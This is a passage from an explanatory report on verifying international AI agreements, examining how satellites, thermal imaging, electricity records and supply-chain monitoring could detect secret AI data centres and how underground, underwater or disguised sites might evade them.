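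Thermal imaging from space is less proven. SatVu, a British company, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its satellites can show when a data centre starts up and which of its substation units and cooling machines are active. Its example is a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. The article is an advertisement to investors, published in January 2026, when SatVu had no working satellite. Its first had operated only from June to December 2023, according to the European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1*. Its second launched on 30 March 2026, and the World Meteorological Organization's *HOTSAT-2* listed it as operational by July, with sample images released.

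*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* notes that HotSat-2, a thermal imaging satellite, works by day and night and has a resolution of 3.5 metres. That is too coarse to count small fans, but FAS expects it to reveal useful features of a building. FAS leaves thermal imaging to future research, so the case for using it to find data centres still rests largely on informed expectation.

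*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay at a nearly constant temperature throughout the day, because a data centre's chips and cooling run continuously. Offices warm up and cool down with their working hours, but a cold store or a chemical plant may not, so a steady temperature would narrow the search without confirming that a building is a data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest using infrared images together with inspections of suspect sites. Each image from the infrared satellite HotSat-2 covers 16 square kilometres, so covering China once would take about 600,000 images. It makes more sense to point such a satellite at places that already look suspicious.

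### How the signs fade with size

Some proposed treaties would apply to 1,000 chips or fewer, and the sites discussed so far are much larger than that. Koopmanschap and Barten examined what cooling equipment smaller sites would need and how many ordinary US buildings have the same kind.

| Size of site | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Share of US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
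|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioning: 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

A site with 10,000 H100e needs about 2,000 square metres of floor space, much less than most buildings with cooling towers. Its cooling towers would stand in tall rows on the ground, unlike the smaller units on the roofs of some commercial buildings. A site with 1,000 H100e could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A hundred H100e fit in a 12-metre shipping container with an ordinary-looking air conditioner outside.

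The paper concludes that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Its only evidence for that exact figure is *Data Center Classifier* (2025), an experiment by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer with a program that sorts images by whether they show a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the two 0.5-megawatt sites was a university cluster.

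This test is too small to prove much. A program that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results would fit a detection limit of 4 megawatts as well as one of 10. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the program recognised. If it recognised ten, its true miss rate for larger sites could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If it recognised thirty, the rate could still be almost 10 per cent. They also do not report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres, which is the most important figure for anyone who wants to search a country with it. They do not describe any of the test sites as deliberately hidden.

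Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The survey of cooling equipment is better evidence that visibility declines somewhere between 1 and 10 megawatts, because it does not depend on the quality of one program. But the survey covers American buildings, and a 1-megawatt site might be more conspicuous in a country where few shops and offices have large chillers.

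A site that stays under a given limit in megawatts can also hold more computation every year. A 10-megawatt site would hold about 5,000 H100e at the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Google's first building in Omaha, and 14,000 at the efficiency of the third. Epoch AI projects a fifth building for 2028 with the same 79 megawatts and about 400,000 H100e, or some 50,000 H100e per 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100e would by then need only 2 megawatts and could probably use the same kind of chillers as a hospital. Anyone with access to new chips can therefore expect the threshold below which satellites stop being useful to rise above 10,000 H100e.

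### Confirming a site and searching a country

Satellites can help researchers map many data centres when they have leads to follow. Epoch AI estimates that by 3 December 2026 it had mapped sites with 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. But nearly all its leads came from people talking openly about data centres. Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites will be too obscure to appear in news, rumours or databases, and that many such sites under 100 megawatts could together amount to significant compute. FAS doubts that analysts could find even very large data centres in photographs without knowing roughly where to look, because the buildings may be too generic.

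Computers can already search the whole planet for some kinds of structure. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) trained a program to find commercial solar plants and onshore wind turbines in high-resolution images, then used a second to filter out false detections. Solar panels and wind turbines look much the same everywhere, and volunteers had already marked many of them on the public map OpenStreetMap, which provided training examples. Data centres vary between companies and countries, and there are far fewer examples to train on. FAS calls automated detection of data centres "primarily conceptual at present".

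Even an excellent program would run into a problem of numbers. Suppose a country has a million large buildings, ten of which are hidden data centres. A program recognises all ten and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others. It will then produce 1,000 false alarms along with the ten correct ones:

10 ÷ (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Only about one flagged building in a hundred is a hidden data centre, even though the program is right about 99.9 per cent of ordinary buildings. These numbers are hypothetical, but the same problem arises whenever the target is very rare. Making the program stricter would reduce false alarms but risk missing some of the ten hidden data centres. Searching for smaller sites would make the problem worse, because there are more small buildings to check and their cooling is less distinctive.

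Showing that a program was this accurate would also take a much larger test than Clymer's. The program would have to check about 3,000 ordinary buildings without a false alarm for us to be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate was below 0.1 per cent. The buildings would need to include plenty of factories, hospitals and cold stores, because a test on houses and barns would make the program look more accurate than it is.

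The program would also flag declared data centres. If inspectors had a register with exact addresses, they could cross these off immediately and spend more time on the rest. They could also concentrate on new construction. The Omaha project took 29 months from land clearing to the opening of its first building, so a government regularly checking free Sentinel-2 images would have had many chances to notice it. Watching for construction would not help find chips that someone had moved into an existing building.

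Inspectors need a different kind of evidence to check the remaining buildings. If a second check cleared 99 per cent of the 1,000 false alarms and none of the real sites, 20 buildings would be left, half of them hidden data centres, which is few enough to visit. But the second check has to make different mistakes from the first. A factory that a program wrongly flags in photographs because of its cooling towers would probably look suspicious in a thermal image too. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest electricity records, which could expose a data centre that looks like an ordinary building but uses far more power.

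## Does the power supply give a data centre away?

A data centre may look like a warehouse from above, but it uses far more electricity. Most sites buy that electricity from a utility, which records how much it delivers. Whether those records would expose a hidden site depends on the site's size and how many other customers use power in the same way.

### From one chip to a whole site

An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts. The servers' ordinary processors and memory, and the network equipment, also need power. With the allowances that Epoch AI uses for Google's data centres, this equipment brings the total to 122 megawatts, and cooling and other overheads bring it to as much as 146. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, puts the figure at about 130 megawatts.

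Published figures for power per chip differ mainly because they include different equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kilowatt per H100, Scher and Thiergart use between 1.2 and 1.3, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb gives 1.4. Some figures give the most a site could draw, and others give its average draw. A utility has to build the connection for the maximum, but the bill depends on actual use. These differences hardly matter to someone looking for 100,000 chips, but they can matter near a legal threshold.

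### What a utility can see

A site drawing 130 megawatts all year uses about 1.1 terawatt-hours, as much as 105,000 average American homes, based on the household figure in EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). A utility can rarely supply that much through existing local lines. The customer has to request a connection long before the site opens, and the utility may need to build a substation and high-voltage lines, which satellites can photograph. Even a site under the sea would need a power cable, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* recommends tracking the ships that lay such cables.

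Requests to connect to the grid give early warning, but many never lead to a connection. According to the EIA, the Texas grid operator had requests for 41 gigawatts of new cryptocurrency mining and had approved planning studies for only 9 gigawatts.

Once a site is running, another clue is that a data centre's load is high and almost flat around the clock, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night. The load may also be unusually large for the building's size. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates, a site with 10,000 H100e would draw 5 kilowatts per square metre of floor, about as much as two electric kettles. A utility that compared consumption with floor area would have good reason to inspect the site.

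The load looks flat only if the meter averages it over minutes or hours. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second, and the power rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a meter on a facility's main supply could detect these cycles. A simple test looks for a peak at one frequency, but overheated chips and congested network links change the pace of a real training run, which blurs the peak. The paper therefore uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a frequency as it drifts.

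In their simulations, the method recognised at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings when the operator claimed to be serving users and did nothing to disguise the training. It wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the readings without a large training run. The team then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one worked, and it concealed up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87 per cent of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, inspectors who watched 1,000 innocent sites for a day would get about one false alarm. In small-scale training, hiding the rhythm also took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

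Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and they warn that other loads with a similar cycle would trigger the alarm. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so a billing meter that adds up consumption over several minutes would miss the cycle. The method could help inspectors check what a known data centre is doing, but only after someone has found the site and installed the meter.

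### Customers with similar loads

A bitcoin mine is probably the closest match to an AI data centre. It is a hall of specialised computers that earn digital coins by guessing the answers to mathematical puzzles, usually day and night. By February 2024 EIA had identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. The 101 mines for which it had capacity figures could together draw 10,275 megawatts (Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this total to all 137). That is an average of about 100 megawatts per mine, enough to power nearly 80,000 H100s. Two mines at a former aluminium smelter in Rockdale, Texas, could each draw up to 500 megawatts.

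EIA found these mines by reading trade publications, financial reports, news articles and the answers that mining companies had given to members of Congress, not by searching electricity records. It said that miners are hard to identify among millions of electricity customers and tend to move when they find cheaper power. It had both a location and a capacity for only 52 sites. EIA planned a compulsory survey for 2024 but discontinued it. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed better tracking of mines as an option for the federal government.

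Most of these companies were not hiding, and some published their plans, but the EIA could only estimate that mining used between 0.6 and 2.3 per cent of US electricity. A government that cannot measure a large, legal industry's electricity use more precisely than that would struggle to notice one secret site in its statistics.

Many other customers use power around the clock. For loads of 10 megawatts, Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital or university campuses. For loads of 1 megawatt, they add hotels, supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges. A hidden site drawing 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100e, would have a load comparable to those of millions of American businesses.

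There are also many ordinary data centres. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide were larger than 10 megawatts, and that 10,000 to 30,000 were larger than 0.1 megawatts. They thought the count of large sites was probably too low, because they lacked data on company-owned and Chinese facilities. The industry has also grown since. EIA now expects 1,400 responses to its planned survey of US data centres of at least one megawatt.

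Existing data centres can hide AI chips as well as cause false alarms. The chips may not need a new grid connection, and the utility already has an explanation for the load. Scher and Thiergart give this as one reason to track chips instead of relying on a search for secret sites. Another is that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to be a useful clue.

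### The search for illegal bitcoin mines

Several governments have searched their grids for hidden computers. Bitcoin mining is legal in Malaysia, but some miners steal the electricity. According to The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025), the authorities fly drones over shops and abandoned houses to look for unexpected heat, and police carry handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. The authorities also follow up residents' complaints about noise.

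The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, is testing meters at local substations as well, according to The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining*. The principle is simple bookkeeping:

electricity leaving the substation − electricity on customers' meters = normal losses + theft

If the difference is larger than normal losses can explain, somebody supplied by that substation is probably taking power without paying.

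Between 2020 and August 2025, the utility found 13,827 premises it suspected of illegal mining, according to DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025). The searches evidently did not stop the practice. Reported losses for that period averaged about RM800 million a year, and in May 2026 a deputy minister still put them at RM700 million a year, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026). A Malaysian telecoms expert told DW that the real figure was probably higher, because the official losses covered only the sites that inspectors had found.

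Comparing the electricity a substation supplies with the amount billed would not expose an AI data centre that pays for all its electricity through a meter. Investigators would have to notice that its consumption was unusual for that type of customer, which is easiest where everyone else uses little. Kuwait's electricity ministry said that cryptocurrency miners were using about 100 homes in the Al-Wafrah district, and that some consumed up to 20 times the normal amount. After a crackdown, the district's consumption fell by 55 per cent, according to The Star's *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025). The same load would have been much less noticeable in an industrial area.

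Hadi Sefidmou, who oversees cryptocurrency mining at Iran's state power company, Tavanir, told the Young Journalists Club, an Iranian news agency, that searches in part of one year had uncovered 2,146 illegal mines. They held 18,360 machines and drew 60 megawatts in total, an average of 28 kilowatts per mine, which is enough for about 20 H100s. The 144 mines with industrial connections were larger and would have averaged about 125 kilowatts if their machines were typical. Investigators can evidently find sites much smaller than a satellite would reveal.

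Officials probably miss most illegal mining machines, though. Mehr News, another Iranian agency, reports an estimate that illegal mining uses about 3,000 megawatts nationwide, and says officials found 35,000 machines in the ten months to January 2026. At three kilowatts each, those machines would have used 105 megawatts, or 3.5 per cent of the estimated total. Another estimate in the same article is that at least three times as many machines are still running as officials find, which would mean officials find at most a quarter. Nobody has measured the true share, and Mehr News warns against treating such estimates as exact.

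Tehran province's power company wants to search more systematically by combining consumption records with a map of unauthorised connections. Mehr News suggests looking for a sharp and lasting rise in one customer's load, heavy use throughout the night, and consumption that does not match the type of property. All three signs would also help to find AI data centres. But a new bakery or cold store could show the same signs, so somebody would still have to visit the site.

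Load records can also help inspectors detect equipment that was switched off during a visit. When officers raided an Iranian industrial estate, they seized nearly 600 machines, which Sefidmou told the Young Journalists Club was only about 40 per cent of the illegal equipment there. The estate's power use had fallen by about 60 per cent while the teams were on site, and he concluded that operators had switched off many machines before they could be found. Inspectors at a suspected data centre could ask for load records from before and during their visit, and check whether the equipment they were shown accounts for the site's usual consumption.

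### Sites that generate their own power

A site with its own power station may not appear in a utility's records. AI developers now build such power stations openly, as xAI did with its turbines in Mississippi. A developer that brings its own generators does not have to wait for the utility to build new lines, and can answer the complaint that data centres push up other customers' bills. In March 2026 Inside Climate News reported on a plan by President Trump for "self-powered" data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that such policies may make off-grid generation normal, and so no longer suspicious in itself.

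Burning fuel on site to generate power also leaves traces. A 130-megawatt site whose generators turn 40 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity burns fuel at a rate of 325 megawatts. That takes about 740,000 cubic metres of natural gas a day, which would almost certainly require a pipeline, or about 780,000 litres of diesel, which would fill some 25 road tankers. Burning that much gas releases around 1,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day. The site also gives off two and a half times as much heat as it would on grid power, because the generators release 195 megawatts of heat on top of the 130 megawatts from the chips.

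An investigator could therefore look for a pipeline, fuel tanks, exhaust stacks or regular tanker traffic, or ask the gas company about its customers. Solar power needs no fuel, but panels with the same average output would cover roughly ten square kilometres, and software can already find large solar farms in satellite images. Smaller sites leave smaller traces of all these kinds. For example, a one-megawatt site running on diesel would need only one tanker about every five days.

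Official reports on power plants can help too. Nearly every US plant reports its generation to EIA. At five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, total generation rose sharply from 2021, when cryptocurrency miners moved in, and the plants used a growing share of the electricity on site. An analyst could look for the same change at other plants. But EIA found these five through press articles and company reports, so the example does not show how well a search without such leads would work.

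A nuclear reactor would avoid most of the fuel traces, since it runs for a long time without new fuel and has no exhaust. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They conclude that a state could feasibly set up hundreds of megawatts of secret power for AI training, though not easily.

The comparison shows that some states can build compact power sources of the right size, but not that they could install one on land without anyone noticing. A reactor must still shed more heat than it produces as electricity, and foreign intelligence agencies already watch nuclear programmes closely. Few countries have built naval reactors, but this is not very reassuring, because they include Russia and the two countries an AI agreement would be especially concerned with, the United States and China.

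### More computation from the same power

The amount of power needed for a given amount of computation is falling quickly. Scher and Thiergart, citing Epoch AI, say that chips do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year. A cluster that matches 100,000 H100s and draws 130 megawatts today would therefore need, after *t* years:

power = 130 MW ÷ 1.6ᵗ

This gives 81 megawatts after one year, 51 after two and 32 after three. After five and a half years, the same work would take less than 10 megawatts, no more than a university campus uses.

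Epoch AI's estimates for Google's data centre in Omaha fit this trend. The estimated computing power for the same electricity grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year between the first building (April 2024) and the third (June 2026). This is weak support, because Epoch AI had to infer which chips Google had installed.

The improvement in efficiency only helps someone who can get the newest chips. The owner of a secret stock of 100,000 H100s would still need about 130 megawatts to run them all in three years' time. Tracking new chips from the factory would therefore make power monitoring more useful, because hidden sites would have to rely on older hardware that uses more electricity for the same work.

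Where new chips do escape, any rule that counts megawatts gets weaker every year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres using more than one megawatt, roughly the power of 1,000 H100s, might have to register. Three years later, the threshold would have to fall to about 0.24 megawatts to cover the same amount of computation, and many more ordinary data centres would have to register.

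Training methods are improving as well. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If both trends continued for three years, a developer with the newest chips and methods could train today's 130-megawatt model in the same time with little more than one megawatt. That model would no longer be at the frontier by then, but if today's models were already dangerous, power monitoring would give little warning that someone was reproducing them.

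### Who has to cooperate

A government is best placed to find a secret data centre when a private company runs it on the government's own territory. The government can order utilities to hand over customer records, although existing energy-reporting laws cover only part of the information it would need. Malaysia, Kuwait and Iran were all in this position and had police to follow up leads from the power data, but they still had trouble keeping up with the miners.

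If the government itself runs the hidden site, it also controls or regulates the utility that holds the evidence. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, say a foreign government could still get power data by obtaining grid records through espionage or by using devices to measure activity on the grid. Economists already use electricity consumption to check governments' economic statistics, but national totals are much too coarse for finding a data centre. Average US demand is about 450,000 megawatts, according to the EIA, and a 130-megawatt site would account for 0.03 per cent of it.

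Inspectors would have to work at the level of local substations, where a 130-megawatt load would be hard to miss. With their own meters there, they could check an AI agreement using Malaysia's method, which is to subtract what known customers use and look for what remains unexplained. The host government would have to allow foreign meters across its grid and share records on its factories and military bases, which few governments would accept. Governments would more easily agree to let inspectors see the records for particular buildings already under suspicion because of satellite images or informants.

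Power records would not clear every suspicious building, though. A chemical plant whose cooling towers look suspicious in a satellite image will probably have a large, steady electricity load too, so only a visit or a reliable informant could clear it. Koopmanschap and Barten regard satellite images and power data as independent, but this example suggests they are not always.

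## How hard is it to find a data centre underground, under water or inside an ordinary building?

Satellite searches for data centres look mainly for cooling equipment and building work. To avoid detection, a state could put its chips underground, on the seabed or in a building that looks like something else. Secret AI sites of these kinds are still hypothetical, so the evidence comes from buried military facilities, commercial underwater data centres and rough calculations. The most detailed study is *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, by James Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser. It concentrates on the seabed and compares the other two options only briefly.

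### Underground

An underground site is easiest to notice while someone is digging it. If Koopmanschap and Barten's floor-area estimate for smaller sites scales linearly, 100,000 H100e would need about 20,000 square metres. With ceilings six metres high, the builders would have to remove 120,000 cubic metres of rock, which is some 320,000 tonnes, or more than 10,000 lorry loads. Satellites can photograph the tunnel entrance, the access road and the heap of rock outside. A project in an existing mine would need less digging, so monitors would also have to look for new activity at old mines.

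Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, was discovered in this way during construction. The United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, days after Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it was building another enrichment plant. US officials said they had been watching the site for several years. The agency then obtained commercial satellite images showing construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Anyone could have bought those images, but would have needed to know which mountain to look at. Iran's partly underground plant at Natanz became publicly known in 2002 because an Iranian opposition group named the place.

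The United States has monitored buried sites since the early Cold War, according to declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *Underground Facilities* (2012). The Hindu quotes the Archive's figure of more than 10,000 such facilities worldwide, many of them in hostile territory. It also reports signs of frustration at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which led the effort and struggled to map some sites, including several in Libya. Intelligence agencies can evidently find many buried facilities, but outsiders can't tell how many they miss. Because so many exist, a newly found tunnel is weak evidence of a secret data centre. Some governments and companies also build underground data centres openly, for protection and more efficient cooling, according to Miller's *Hardened compute* (2026).

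An underground data centre still has to get rid of its chips' heat. Heat travels only a few metres into solid rock in a year, so the rock around a 130-megawatt site could not absorb it for long. Nearly all of the heat has to leave through air shafts or in water, and a thermal camera may detect where it comes out. The site also needs a power line or a supply of fuel.

Investigators who already suspect a site can use geophysical sensors, which measure vibrations, sound, electromagnetic fields or gravity. Koopmanschap and Barten mention the vibrations of fans and cooling compressors, and the electromagnetic emissions of the computers. The sensors have to be close to the site, so their paper calls this method "a confirmation tool, not a search tool".

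The US Army once compared six tunnel-detection methods by testing them on a known tunnel under the Mexican border at Otay Mesa, California. The best all-purpose method used radio waves to induce currents in metal inside the tunnel, then picked up the signals those currents gave off. It would respond to a data centre's cables, but also to a mine's pipes and wiring. A gravity survey can reveal a cavity, because there is less mass below the instrument, but not what the cavity contains. Vibrations can show that machines are running day and night, as they would in a data centre, but mines also run fans and pumps continuously. None of these sensors can identify an AI chip, so they would mainly be used to justify an inspection.

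Scientists advising the US government have long treated finding a tunnel and working out what is inside it as separate problems. *Tunnel Detection* (Vesecky, Nierenberg and Despain, 1980) covers the first, and *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Abarbanel, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999) covers the second.

Repairs underground are about as easy as on the surface, and the repairs themselves leave few signs. But all the technicians and spare parts have to pass through a small number of entrances. Regular satellite images could show activity there, such as a full car park at a supposedly disused mine.

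### Under water

An underwater data centre is a sealed capsule of servers on the seabed, cooled by seawater and connected by cable to a power supply and the internet. Operators have an ordinary commercial reason to build one. Cooling takes about a third of a conventional data centre's electricity but a tenth of an underwater one's, the engineer Li Zhen of Tsinghua University said in City News Service's *Waves with World's First Wind Power Undersea Data Center*.

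Microsoft was the first to try putting a data centre under water, in Project Natick. It put one rack of servers off California for several months in 2015, then a capsule with 864 servers off the Scottish islands of Orkney from 2018 to 2020. The Orkney capsule drew 240 kilowatts and contained no graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. Its servers failed at about an eighth of the rate on land. *China's New Underwater Data Center Has An Unexpected Power Source* (Knapp, 2026) reports 6 failures among 855 servers under water and 8 among 135 on land. With so few failures, the true land rate could be anywhere from 3 to 24 times the underwater rate. *World's 1st wind-powered underwater data center in China* (Canakci, 2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed the end of the project in June 2024, and that industry experts considered the idea workable but hard to expand economically.

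Only the Chinese company Highlander now runs commercial underwater data centres, through its subsidiary HiCloud. It placed its first commercial capsule off the island of Hainan in 2023 and a second, with about 400 servers, in February 2025. It eventually wants 100 capsules there. A wind-powered site off Shanghai followed in May 2026, and China Telecom has installed AI chips in it, according to The Indian Express' *How China built world's first wind-powered underwater data centre off Shanghai*. Teague and colleagues put the Shanghai site at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026, enough for roughly 2,000 H100s, and note that part of the structure is above the water. The 24 megawatts often given in news reports is its planned size.

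A secret site for training a frontier model would have to be far bigger. Teague and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 H100e that draws 150 to 200 megawatts. If each underwater capsule drew two megawatts, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules and cover 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. No independently verified underwater capsule has drawn that much power, and at one megawatt each, the cluster would need twice as many. Teague and colleagues give these figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates, and much of their information about existing sites comes from the companies or the press.

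Power and cooling would not be serious obstacles, because submarine cables already carry several times as much power as the cluster would need and the surrounding water is cold. Cost might not be an obstacle either. The Shanghai project cost about $226 million. At the same price per planned megawatt, the larger cluster would cost $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion, which a large state could afford.

Repairs are the main difficulty in running a hidden training cluster. The chips exchange data through a dense network of switches and optical cables. Technicians maintain this network by hand, for example by unplugging and reseating connectors or cleaning dust off the fibres. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour.

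People have to touch the machines less often than those numbers suggest. Meta reported that automated systems handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual work. But restarting a training run does not repair a broken part, and broken parts accumulate in a sealed capsule. If every interruption had permanently disabled a server with eight chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have lost about a fifth of them in 54 days. Most failures are less serious, though a single broken switch can cut off many servers at once. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could make up for the missing repairs with a great deal of spare equipment, but that this would be very expensive and slow. They think such a project would make sense only for someone who valued secrecy above cost and performance.

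### Heat, sound and ships

Once the capsules are running, satellites are unlikely to find them. Ordinary cameras cannot see that deep, and radar gets almost no reflection from submerged objects. Thermal cameras would also have trouble detecting them, because the heat spreads through a large volume of water. Teague and colleagues expect the surface to warm by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees in most open coastal waters. Satellites have tracked warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant has about 30 times the power and releases its water at the surface in one place. The sharp images from HotSat-2 would not help much, because the satellite lacks the pair of infrared channels scientists use to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air.

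Sound is somewhat more promising. The transformers in the capsules hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, which means 100 or 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate the combined hum at 127 to 147 decibels one metre away, compared with about 156 for an offshore wind turbine. (Underwater decibels are not comparable with those in air.) A sensor could pick up the hum until it faded to about 75 decibels, which gives a rough range in metres of

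r = 10^((S − 75) ÷ 15)

where *S* is the loudness at one metre. The lower estimate gives 3 kilometres and the higher one 60. Since sound fades faster than this in real coastal waters, the authors prefer a range of 5 to 20 kilometres. Even that is uncertain, because an error of 15 decibels in the loudness, which they consider possible, would change the distance in the formula by a factor of ten.

Because the sensors would have to be so close, monitors would probably need to place them inside the country's territorial waters, within 22 kilometres of its coast. A hum alone would not prove that a data centre is there, since ships' generators, wind farms, offshore platforms and pumping stations produce the same frequency. Investigators would have to establish that the source never moves and that nobody has declared an installation there, so a register of seabed equipment would help. A small underwater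 drone with sonar could image the whole cluster in a few passes. But an alert coastguard would probably notice the drone, and inspectors would need an agreement that gives them the right to use one. Teague and colleagues add that a state that refused such surveys would attract suspicion.

Monitors have a better chance of catching the project before the capsules reach the seabed. Building the capsules takes the skills of a submarine yard, and only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards worldwide could make the capsules, and satellites can already follow work at shipyards. Laying the cables takes specialised ships. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay heavy power cables. Commercial ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and a radar satellite can spot a ship that has switched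 its transmitter off. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience with underwater data centres, so a government that hired one of them would risk a leak from the company's staff.

Watching yards and ships would miss a cable laid before monitoring began, or one that looked like part of ordinary commercial work. The growth of the industry could be a bigger problem. Knapp reports that HiCloud has an agreement for a 500-megawatt underwater site, more than twice the size of the hypothetical secret cluster. If factories began to mass-produce capsules for such projects, another hundred would be hard to notice. Repair visits would then be a more lasting clue, because ships would have to keep returning to the same patch of sea. The operator could make fewer visits only by letting more of the cluster fail.

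### Inside an ordinary building

Teague and colleagues think a data centre is easier to hide in an ordinary industrial building than on the seabed or in a mine. The equipment arrives in normal deliveries, staff come and go like any other workers, and there is little unusual construction to photograph. A hundred thousand H100s fit into 12,500 servers of about 130 kilograms each, which by weight is fewer than a hundred lorry loads. Digging an underground site of the same capacity would produce more than 10,000 loads of rock.

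Besides chips, a data centre needs transformers, switchgear, chillers, backup generators and network equipment, all in proportion to its power. Baker and colleagues suggest asking the suppliers of these specialised components for their records. An investigator could look for buyers whose declared business doesn't explain the order, such as a furniture warehouse that buys enough chillers for a hospital. Shell companies can hide who the buyer is, but the installers still need to know the address.

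People who know about a hidden data centre are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names on the published list of contributors to GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists leave out many others who would know about a secret site, including builders, maintenance workers and suppliers' employees. A state would probably choose a smaller group and watch its members closely, and AI systems that take over engineering work could shrink the group further. But disguising a building takes extra work, and Baker and colleagues think that both disguised and underground sites would probably cost more and involve more accomplices than a data centre whose builders did not have to worry about satellites.

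The building still gives off heat and uses electricity after the builders have left. Governments could use drones to look for the heat, as Malaysia does to find illegal bitcoin mines. Aircraft and drones can also photograph a building from the side and in much finer detail than a satellite, which may help identify equipment that looks ambiguous from above. But a government that is hiding a data centre can close its airspace to them. Intercepting internet traffic would add little, because the distinctive exchange of data between chips stays on the site's internal network.

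These traces make large sites harder to hide than small ones. A building with 100,000 H100e needs cooling for more than 100 megawatts, so it would have to pass for a very large factory, and there are relatively few of those to check. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 AI chips if it could get the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they expect sites near the top of that range to be difficult to hide. They warn that researchers have barely studied active concealment. The only upper limit they give is the number of untraceable chips, on the order of a million, and a hidden cluster would be that large only if a single owner had collected them all.

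### Comparing the three

| | During construction | In operation | During maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground | Tunnel entrances, heaps of rock, lorries | Warm air or water at outlets, power or fuel supply, vibrations nearby | Staff and parts at a few entrances |
| Under water | Capsules at shipyards, cable-laying ships | A faint hum, shapes on sonar | Ships returning to the same place |
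| Ordinary building | Orders for cooling and electrical equipment | Heat and power use that do not fit the building's declared purpose | Staff, spare parts |

Underwater sites would be the hardest to find once they were running, but probably the easiest to detect before then. A disguised building would show little during construction, but its heat, electricity bills and employees could give it away for years afterwards. Underground sites leave clues at both stages, which may be why intelligence agencies have found so many of them. Teague and colleagues rank the seabed last among a violator's options. This is plausible but remains a judgement, because they calculated what an underwater site would involve but didn't do so for the other two.

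The start date of an agreement matters most for seabed sites. If a state laid the cables and sank the capsules a year earlier, monitors would have missed their best chance to detect the site, although old ship-tracking records might still show which vessels had visited the area. Monitors could look for the digging of an underground site in old satellite images, which they could buy. A late start would matter less for a disguised building, because it gives off heat and uses power for as long as the chips are running.

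Monitoring the supply chain for seabed data centres also takes little work, because there are only about 60 ships and a few dozen yards to follow. That makes it worth doing even if few states would build on the seabed. Checking warehouses and factories would take far more people, and most of the leads would have to come from suppliers, power companies and employees.

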